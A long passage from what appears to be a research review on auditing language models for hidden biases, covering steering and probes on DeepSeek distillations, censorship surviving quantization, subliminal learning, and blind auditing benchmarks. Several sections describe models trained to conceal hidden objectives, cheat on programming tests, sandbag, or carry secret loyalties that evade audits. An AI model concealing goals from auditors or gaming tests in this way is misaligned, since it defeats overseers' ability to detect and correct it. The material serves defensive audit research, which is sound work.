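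Cyberey and Evans note that a vendor could use such a vector to make a model stricter for some users than for others. The weights and system prompt would stay the same, so an auditor with copies of both could still miss the restriction.

Cyberey and Evans also studied three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training Qwen models on its output. These models skipped their usual reasoning on 60 to 75 per cent of 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, but on at most 5 per cent of harmful or harmless prompts. The researchers found a vector for this behaviour as well. When they used it to restore the middle-sized model's reasoning, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen protests are taboo in China, which is further evidence of suppressed knowledge.

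The same model's answers about Taiwan are harder to interpret. Without steering, it repeated Beijing's position. With moderate steering it said the issue is complex, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. There is no particular reason to treat any one of these answers as the model's real opinion. An auditor can check a recovered fact about 1989 against the historical record, but has no comparable way to choose the right amount of steering on a contested political question.

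### Bias that output tests miss

Steering can also reveal bias that the usual output tests miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) examines gender and race in simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnoses.

For the loan test, they took 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset and asked models to classify each person as a good or bad credit risk. In the output test, they described each applicant once as female and once as male. Llama-3.1-8B's probability of predicting bad credit was on average 0.7 percentage points lower for women, a gap many auditors would ignore.

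For the internal test, they marked the applicant's gender as unknown in the text. They removed any trace of gender that remained along the steering vector, then steered the activations in 11 steps from masculine ($\lambda=-1$) to feminine ($\lambda=1$). They fitted a straight line to the predictions:

$$\hat y=a+S\lambda$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of bad credit, $a$ is the prediction at the neutral point, and the slope $S$ measures how sensitive the model is to gender. For Llama, $S$ was −5.1 percentage points from neutral to fully feminine, so the full difference between masculine and feminine would be about 10 points. The output test's 0.7 points is already the full difference between male and female, so the gap between the two tests is larger than the published figures suggest.

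An internal effect could be an artefact of steering, so Cyberey and colleagues looked for it in ordinary outputs. They removed the stated gender again and gave applicants first names from American birth records. With the most strongly gendered names, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the internal estimate. It fell to 1.3 points when they included names at least 90 per cent female or male. That is a large drop for a small change in gender composition. Names given to only one sex may be unusual in other ways, such as being rare, which may explain part of the gap.

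The test with names needs no access to the model's internals, so a black-box auditor could have found the same bias. But the auditor would have had to think of using names after a more obvious test had detected almost no bias.

The results for race are more confusing. In the trial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, written in either African American or mainstream white English. Saul-7B, a model for legal work, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often. Steering towards Black identity gave a sensitivity of almost 20 points with one steering vector, but less than 5 with a second vector based on different texts. When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones, and the other three models also tended to convict Black defendants less often.

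Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models may not associate dialects with race as the dataset's labels do. Developers may also have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Whatever the reason, a sensitivity score shows that a model's prediction depends on something linked to race, but it does not predict how the model will treat a particular defendant. An auditor then has to investigate that dependence with real inputs.

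The method found little bias on admissions and medical questions. Most models showed differences of less than 1 point in the output tests, and the internal scores were similarly low. Steering by gender barely changed the influence of credit history, savings and other legitimate factors. The same procedure could in principle measure how much a model's answers depend on which government a question concerns, but the paper doesn't test political subjects.

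### Whether derived models inherit a bias

Many companies build products on model weights that others have released. Studies differ on whether DeepSeek's distilled models inherit R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues gave six of these models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and each model censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of them. The three distilled models that Cyberey and Evans tested refused 25, 32 and 44 per cent of their sensitive prompts.

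The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. Naseh and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from their set. They also examined a public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them. Cyberey and Evans drew on public collections of this kind, so some of the refusals they counted may have reflected ordinary caution.

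The models often skipped their reasoning on political prompts but rarely on harmful ones, a difference that caution alone can't explain. Nearly all refusals on political prompts came without reasoning. Small differences in how a test program formats a prompt can affect whether these models reason, so the two teams may have observed different behaviour from the same weights.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss, instead of using a fixed set of prompts. The program gets the model to list sensitive subjects and write requests about each one, then records a subject as forbidden if the model declines at least half of the requests. On a model whose training data is published, the program found about 30 of the 36 subjects the model had been trained to refuse.

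The program found that DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled model based on Meta's Llama, declined to discuss Taiwan, Chinese human rights and other political subjects that Llama would discuss. The researchers did not detect these restrictions when they asked the model to list its forbidden topics. The finding is compatible with the low rate that Naseh and colleagues found for the same model, because a search for forbidden subjects can find some even if the model rarely refuses.

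Falsehoods may not carry over to derived models in the same way as refusals. In early trials for *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the same Llama-based model gave far fewer false answers than R1, and the researchers dropped it from their study. But CrowdStrike found that political words affected the security of code from a Llama-based version of R1. A company that checks a derived model for one of these problems could easily miss another.

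A small amount of training data can pass on censorship. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and censored other Chinese political subjects more often than before. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed about the same, so the checks that developers usually run on a new model would not have revealed the change.

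### Removing a bias by retraining

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship by retraining it on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers.

They also compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with that of answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting past its censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges only chose the more accurate answer in each pair, so these figures do not measure how accurate either model was, but they show that a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more reliable.

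The removal was also less stable than Perplexity's own tests suggested. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits, which is called quantization, to make the model cheaper to run. Rager and colleagues examined a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 with 16-bit weights and with 8-bit weights. The 8-bit version refused to answer on ten groups of Chinese political subjects, and the 16-bit version answered on all ten. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and gave the same stock apology as R1.

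Rounding can erase small changes made by retraining. A weight that moves from 0.50 to 0.53, for example, returns to 0.5 when rounded to the nearest tenth. Something like this may have restored the censorship, although the paper doesn't trace the cause. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running the 8-bit version, while its developers had tested the 16-bit one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Until then, its customers could get censored answers from a model Perplexity had advertised as uncensored.

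### Traits passed on through number sequences

In the Taiwan experiment, a developer could have found the added examples by searching the data for political words. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preference from number sequences. The same search would find nothing there, because researchers discard any sequence that contains anything but numbers before training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* casts doubt on how far such traits would spread in practice. LoRA, the training method to which the paper attributes the effect, adds to the original weights $W_0$ the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$:

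$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of these tables, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. With 10,000 number lists, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at higher ranks, and absent when the researchers trained all the weights.

The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. An untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal. The researchers trained a copy on numbers generated by a model told to love wolves, using a system prompt that identified the copy as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the copy mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.9 per cent when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

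This makes the effect an unreliable way to spread a bias, but an auditor could easily miss it when it occurs. Someone who tested the copy with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had a weaker preference for wolves than the original model. The experiments covered only favourite animals, trees and bands, and the researchers saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Earlier work found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its retraining service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA was responsible there.

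### Limits of white-box tests

A probe can find only the property that its training examples define. If the examples contrast accurate and inaccurate statements, the probe may miss an answer about Xinjiang that correctly describes new roads and schools but leaves out the detention camps. Likewise, a steering vector for gender doesn't show how a model treats Taiwan. Auditors therefore have to suspect a particular bias before they can use either method to look for it.

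Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this dependence on prior suspicion. They break activations down into many separate features, which researchers label afterwards. But when *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested one, most of the features just reflected words already in the text. The topic search by Rager and colleagues also needs less prior suspicion, but it detects only refusals and can't show whether a developer intended them.

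Linear probes and steering vectors also assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts don't, and a test along one direction could miss part of a bias that involves several.

Even with open weights, these tests require powerful computers. The researchers who tested the Qwen3 models used probes and steering only on models that fit on a single graphics processor. For DeepSeek R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, they used methods that change only the input.

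Outsiders cannot use probes or steering on closed models, because both require access to activations. Even the search by Rager and colleagues needs an API feature that Anthropic offered in 2025 but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. The Oversight Board could count how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write flyers about Xi Jinping, but it could not examine the activations behind those refusals. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can do that.

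## Testing audit methods on models with planted biases

An auditor who can access a model's activations still needs to know how reliable the tools for reading them are. If a search of a commercial model finds no bias, the model may have none, or the method may be too weak to detect one. Researchers therefore test audit methods by training a bias into a model without telling the auditor what it is, then counting how often the auditor finds it. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

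Naturally censored models can similarly be used to test whether audit methods uncover withheld facts. But nobody has a complete list of DeepSeek R1's political leanings to check an auditor's report against.

### Blind auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of them found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, reports that teams succeeded by inspecting features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's activations.

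This is encouraging for white-box auditing, but three successes in four attempts on one model can't establish a general success rate, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which false alarms were a serious problem. A blind team classified one of five models correctly, then two of five with more access, and wrongly flagged harmless models.

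### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of the last. Their benchmark has 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The four differ in whether the model learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in which of two methods the researchers used to train the model not to admit it.

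Only some of the behaviours are value biases, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The other behaviours include flattery, invented citations and cheating on programming tests.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. This scoring is generous, since an auditor who made ten different accusations against a real company, at least nine of them wrong, would have little credibility. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

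| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of a reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
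| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools bypass the usual exchange between a user and an assistant. In the first, the model continues a piece of text with no chat format. In the second, it writes what a user might type next, which can reveal the sort of conversation it trained on. In the third, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues it. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. All this counts as black-box access because it doesn't involve activations, but an ordinary chat app offers none of these tools, so the 35.5 per cent for plain conversation is closer to what most outsiders could expect.

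White-box tools helped the investigator with some models but not others. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

How a model had acquired its behaviour greatly affected how often audits succeeded. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On that hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which type a future commercial model would resemble.

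Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so these rates also don't show how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model.

### When a tool works and the audit still fails

An investigator can get a useful clue from a tool and still miss the hidden behavior, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". In a model biased against AI regulation, one of their sparse autoencoders picked out features related to AI governance. The investigator then asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. In a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder also found relevant features, concerning the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

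Investigator agents also did not always use the useful tools they had. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. The helper model probably accounts for so much of the improvement because it does this work automatically.

Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 without them. But its success on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve sabotage, and the investigator explored less on its own when it had the summaries.

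A high accuracy score for a probe or an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that an audit using it would succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap between accuracy and audit success may narrow as agents become more capable. If it does, their white-box results will be a poor guide to what those tools can eventually do.

### How many prompts a rare bias needs

Suppose a bias shows in a share $p$ of the prompts that people send. One random prompt misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent prompts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the bias at least once, the auditor sets that probability to 0.05 and solves for $n$:

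$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Share of prompts that show the bias | Random prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A test of 500 random prompts can find no bias even if the model is biased on one prompt in 200. Rare biases can also affect many people. If a service answers a million prompts a day and 0.1 per cent of its answers are biased, it gives about 1,000 biased answers a day.

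A program can easily send 3,000 prompts, but the formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every biased answer. In the study of vision-language models by Yang and colleagues, the AI judge caught only 44 per cent of the answers that most human experts considered reframed. With a judge like that, an auditor would need about 6,800 prompts to find a bias that shows in 0.1 per cent of prompts. If the judge also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, 3,000 prompts produce about 30 false alarms and 3 real cases. Someone then has to tell them apart, and a single answer often doesn't contain enough evidence.

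The formula also requires audit prompts that resemble what users send. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An auditor who never claimed to work there could send a million prompts without seeing this behaviour.

Targeted questions can greatly reduce the number of prompts an auditor needs to find a bias. If 2 per cent of prompts are political, one political prompt in 20 concerns Taiwan, and a model slants every answer about Taiwan, the bias appears in 0.1 per cent of all answers. An auditor who samples only political prompts needs 59 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the bias, and one who asks about Taiwan needs one. But an auditor who asks 3,000 questions about abortion and taxation will miss it.

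Auditors of Chinese models know roughly where to look because the national standard lists the political risks, but a company that secretly favoured an advertiser would publish no such list. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, studied this kind of bias in small Llama models. One model had a hidden preference for owls and another for the soft drink Fanta, and each preference rarely showed outside its own topic. Two AI auditing agents investigated the models without knowing the topic. Petri, which was instructed to look for preferences, identified the owl bias in 37 per cent of 30 sessions and the Fanta bias in 33 per cent. The agent from AuditBench identified them in 13 and 17 per cent respectively.

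Repeating the audit doesn't solve the problem. With a 37 per cent success rate per session, an auditor who runs five independent sessions has a 90 per cent chance of getting the answer "owls" at least once. But the other sessions may produce different answers, and an auditor who doesn't already know the right one can't tell which it is. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits also mostly missed narrow secret loyalties. Detection improved when the auditor knew whom the model favoured, but it was still low.

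### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who can't guess the topic of the bias may still be able to compare the suspect model with the model its developer started from. Training that adds a bias usually also changes the model's word probabilities slightly on unrelated prompts, even when the visible text stays the same.

Talaei and colleagues use these small differences by attaching a small set of trainable numbers to the base model and training this add-on to imitate the suspect model's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mainly copies the strongest consistent one. With the add-on, the base model expresses the hidden preference much more openly than the suspect model did.

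Petri's success rose to 70 per cent for owls and 100 per cent for Fanta. The AuditBench agent's success rose to 30 per cent for owls and 67 per cent for Fanta, although its improvement on owls, from 4 sessions to 9, could be due to chance. Larger add-ons also learned the Fanta preference, but Petri identified it in at most 47 per cent of sessions with any of them. Talaei and colleagues attribute part of the small add-on's advantage to its similarity to the way they planted the biases. The method may therefore work less well on biases that arose in other ways, though they report that it also worked on a different model family and after further post-training.

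Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test how easily a model learns a behaviour. They train it on obvious examples while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with less change than a model that doesn't. Their measure is

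$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

where $e_p$ is the score for the behaviour after training a share $p$ of those weights, and $e_1$ is the score after training all of them. If the scores are 3 and 5, for example, $R$ is 0.6. For Qwen3.6-35B, with 5 per cent of the weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and zero for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger the first behaviour in this model and none that trigger the other two.

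The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unmodified Qwen3-14B. The training examples only had to be on a related topic. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples were dismissive of safety checks and in favour of releasing powerful systems quickly. An auditor would therefore need a rough idea of the bias, but not the situation that triggers it. Kane and colleagues picked these seven models partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly, and the researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

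### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The prompt calculation, for example, assumes that the auditor's sample resembles real use. They also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who sees only outputs can't study a filter separately from the model behind it or rely on the model's explanations of its decisions.

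They want auditors to have white-box access and information about how the developer built the system, including its training data and internal test results. One of their examples is a model that might adapt its answers to conservative or liberal users. Output tests can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence against such adaptation if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was answering. In practice, a capable model will almost certainly represent something the user has just written, so auditors should rarely expect this result.

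The case for black-box audits starts from the fact that users encounter only a model's behaviour, so a pattern in the activations that never changes an answer harms nobody. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice and don't depend on a theory of its inner workings. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions might suggest.

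The argument for judging models by their behaviour is convincing about what counts as harm, but less so about how to find it. A black-box result is reliable only for the prompts the auditor tried. In the loan experiment by Cyberey and colleagues, an internal test pointed to a gender gap that the first output test had barely detected, and a second output test then confirmed part of it. It seems sensible to combine the two kinds of access this way, using internal evidence to decide where to look and outputs to check whether the bias reaches users.

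AuditBench's best tools needed no activations, which gives black-box methods some support. However, plain conversation failed in almost two-thirds of attempts even with ten guesses, so there is little support for the idea that conversation alone is enough. Casper and colleagues also count retraining as a white-box technique. Results from Kane and colleagues support them on this, although a company could offer such retraining through an API without releasing its weights.

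Whether internal tools help can also depend on the bias. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of Llama, each with one of three planted medical biases. Each version favoured either a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten answers that showed the bias and then had 15 turns to investigate. A judge scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

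All three internal tools that Wang and colleagues tried improved the score for race, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for age by 0.21 points. The auditor did best without internal tools when the model's written reasoning openly used the patient's sex, age or race (correlation 0.79). Real audits would be harder because the auditor would not start with ten biased answers, as it did in this study.

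### How closely planted biases resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant a bias by briefly training a finished model further on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models and found that this training leaves traces in the activations strong enough to reveal its subject. Ordinary post-training mixes many subjects and aims, so its traces should be weaker and more spread out. White-box tools may therefore work better on planted biases than on real ones.

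Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to build 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of the internal tools still varied greatly between training methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original post-training data instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder to find when the model had learned them from another model's answers.

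Both results matter for political bias because a developer following China's standard would probably mix its safety examples with other post-training data, and many companies train models on answers from R1 or related models. But Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller in commercial models.

Planting a bias can also damage the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined one public set of planted models and found that the models scored less than half as well as their base model on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. However, making models more realistic doesn't consistently make their biases harder to find. A tool that examines a model's internals found more evidence of racial bias in the race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less evidence of gender bias in the gender-biased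 models that kept more of their general chat ability.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues found that adding general chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, and they advise against adding it without another reason.

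Biases that come from government rules can be easier to audit than planted ones. They cover many subjects, most of which the rules name, and a direct question about Tiananmen Square is often enough to reveal a refusal. The AuditBench models had extra training against admitting their behaviour, so they better represent a developer trying to deceive auditors than one openly complying with a published law. Reframing is harder to compare, because an answer can adopt an official viewpoint without any single sentence revealing it.

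Biases from pretraining data are less like the ones planted in benchmark models. State-coordinated text can affect a model's tone on many questions, and this kind of bias can't be summed up in one sentence, as an AuditBench model's can ("prefers Russia's interests"). Comparing the model with its base model may not help, because the base model was trained on the same text.

The Llama models that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese state news are a better starting point for a test, because the researchers know what text they added and have a copy of the model without it. A benchmark could mix models like these with others trained on ordinary Chinese web text, and score auditors on whether they can identify the ones trained on state news.

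## What developers disclose and what they keep secret

Developers could spare auditors much of this work by stating which values they train into their models, which instructions they add and which subjects they restrict. In several well-known cases, companies offered an explanation only after users noticed something strange.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt

In early 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. Its answers soon became much milder. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted that a February change to the system prompt had shielded the two men from the accusation, and it blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee.

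On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people on X about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when they had asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document it. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorized change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the person who made the change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not reveal who it was.

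xAI promised to tighten its reviews, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The published record soon proved incomplete. In July, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line does not appear in any of the prompts xAI had published until then. The company was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommends a system that publishes each new prompt automatically. Without something like that, readers have only the company's word that the published prompt is the one in use.

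The prompt may not have been the only cause. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before. Tests in April gave the same result, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. A routine model update or different search results could also have softened the answers, and outsiders could not check. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked the company to disclose its other controls too.

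### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4, released in July 2025, had a bias that publishing all its prompts would not have revealed. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

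MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the discovery to the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer concerned Musk's views. Willison heard about it from Howard but traces the discovery to earlier posts by other users. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that people saw the same behaviour on abortion and immigration. Grok didn't do this every time. When one user asked Willison's question, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

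Grok readily showed Willison its system prompt, which instructed it to look for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it had inferred that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. In a small experiment that fits this guess, he asked whom "one" should support instead of asking for Grok's own view, and Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

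On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation and published a new line in the prompt, which requires Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It published nothing about the training that produced the habit. If xAI's account is right, nobody at the company chose this bias, so an honest list of the company's choices would not have included it.

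Users noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions because the chat product displayed the model's searches and a summary of its reasoning. Willison noted when the model came out that developers using it through the API could not see the reasoning, so a company that built a product on it might have passed on Musk's opinions without knowing.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. According to MobileSyrup, users soon found that it produced racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to images of America's Founding Fathers. Critics including Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature within weeks of its launch (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The episode later became the main example in the American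 executive order on "woke AI".

The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to account for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

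Raghavan disclosed an aim that users could previously only infer from the pictures. He did not publish the instructions or training examples behind it, or explain whether "tuned" meant changing the model's weights or rewriting users' requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not promise to publish results that outsiders could check.

Google intended Gemini to show a range of people by default but apparently did not know that it would produce the images of soldiers. Few readers would have predicted those images even if Google had announced its aim at launch. Early disclosure might still have helped by giving testers a reason to try historical subjects.

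### What the Transparency Index measures

The most systematic record of what AI companies normally disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering a piece of information that a company could publish. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with some help from an AI agent.

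Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points to about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall since then exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. The drop in cooperation is clearer evidence of growing secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

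Three groups of indicators bear most directly on values. The table gives the number that each company satisfied, worked out from the published percentages.

| Company | Acquiring training data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) | Model behaviour policy (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 3 |
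| xAI | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies are much more willing to describe how a model should behave than what they trained it on. The 13 companies scored an average of 67 per cent for disclosing behaviour policy, 31 per cent for how they acquired data and 15 per cent for the data's properties. Those properties include the mix of languages, which matters for estimating the influence of Chinese state media. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their only point for data properties by disclosing the size of their data, so only IBM and possibly the business software company Writer disclosed the mix.

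Another indicator covers the instructions that companies give to people who write training examples. These instructions probably reveal more about values than anything else on the list, because they define what counts as a good answer. OpenAI satisfied one of the 12 indicators in this group, and xAI satisfied none.

A company could score well for behaviour policy without mentioning that its model repeats an official position on Taiwan. The four indicators cover a list of permitted and prohibited behaviours, a description of the desired style of response, the system prompt, and access to the model's intermediate reasoning. The researchers checked whether a company had published this information, not whether its models behaved accordingly. DeepSeek scored as well as OpenAI, and R1's visible reasoning would account for one of DeepSeek's points.

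No indicator specifically covers tests of political bias or government requests to change a model's answers. One indicator covers differences in policy between regions, and another covers quantization, the rounding of weights that brought back censorship in Perplexity's version of R1. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced.

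### Published rules and prompts

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the fullest public statements of how a developer wants its models to behave. The Model Spec calls for an objective point of view by default and rules out steering users towards an agenda. Under the constitution, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

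Critics can test a model against these documents. If it gives an unprompted opinion on abortion, a reader can compare the answer with the published rule and call the answer a failure. Without the rule, the developer could claim that it had intended the answer.

The documents contain much less about how the developer applies the rules. Whoever writes or grades the training examples makes most of the hard decisions about what "objective" and "fair" mean, and the public cannot see those examples. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully match the documents. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models but not some specialized ones, so a customer with a specialized model cannot assume the same rules apply.

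System prompts are more concrete because they are the exact text the model receives. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. xAI still listed a public collection of Grok prompts in October 2025, but it may not have been up to date.

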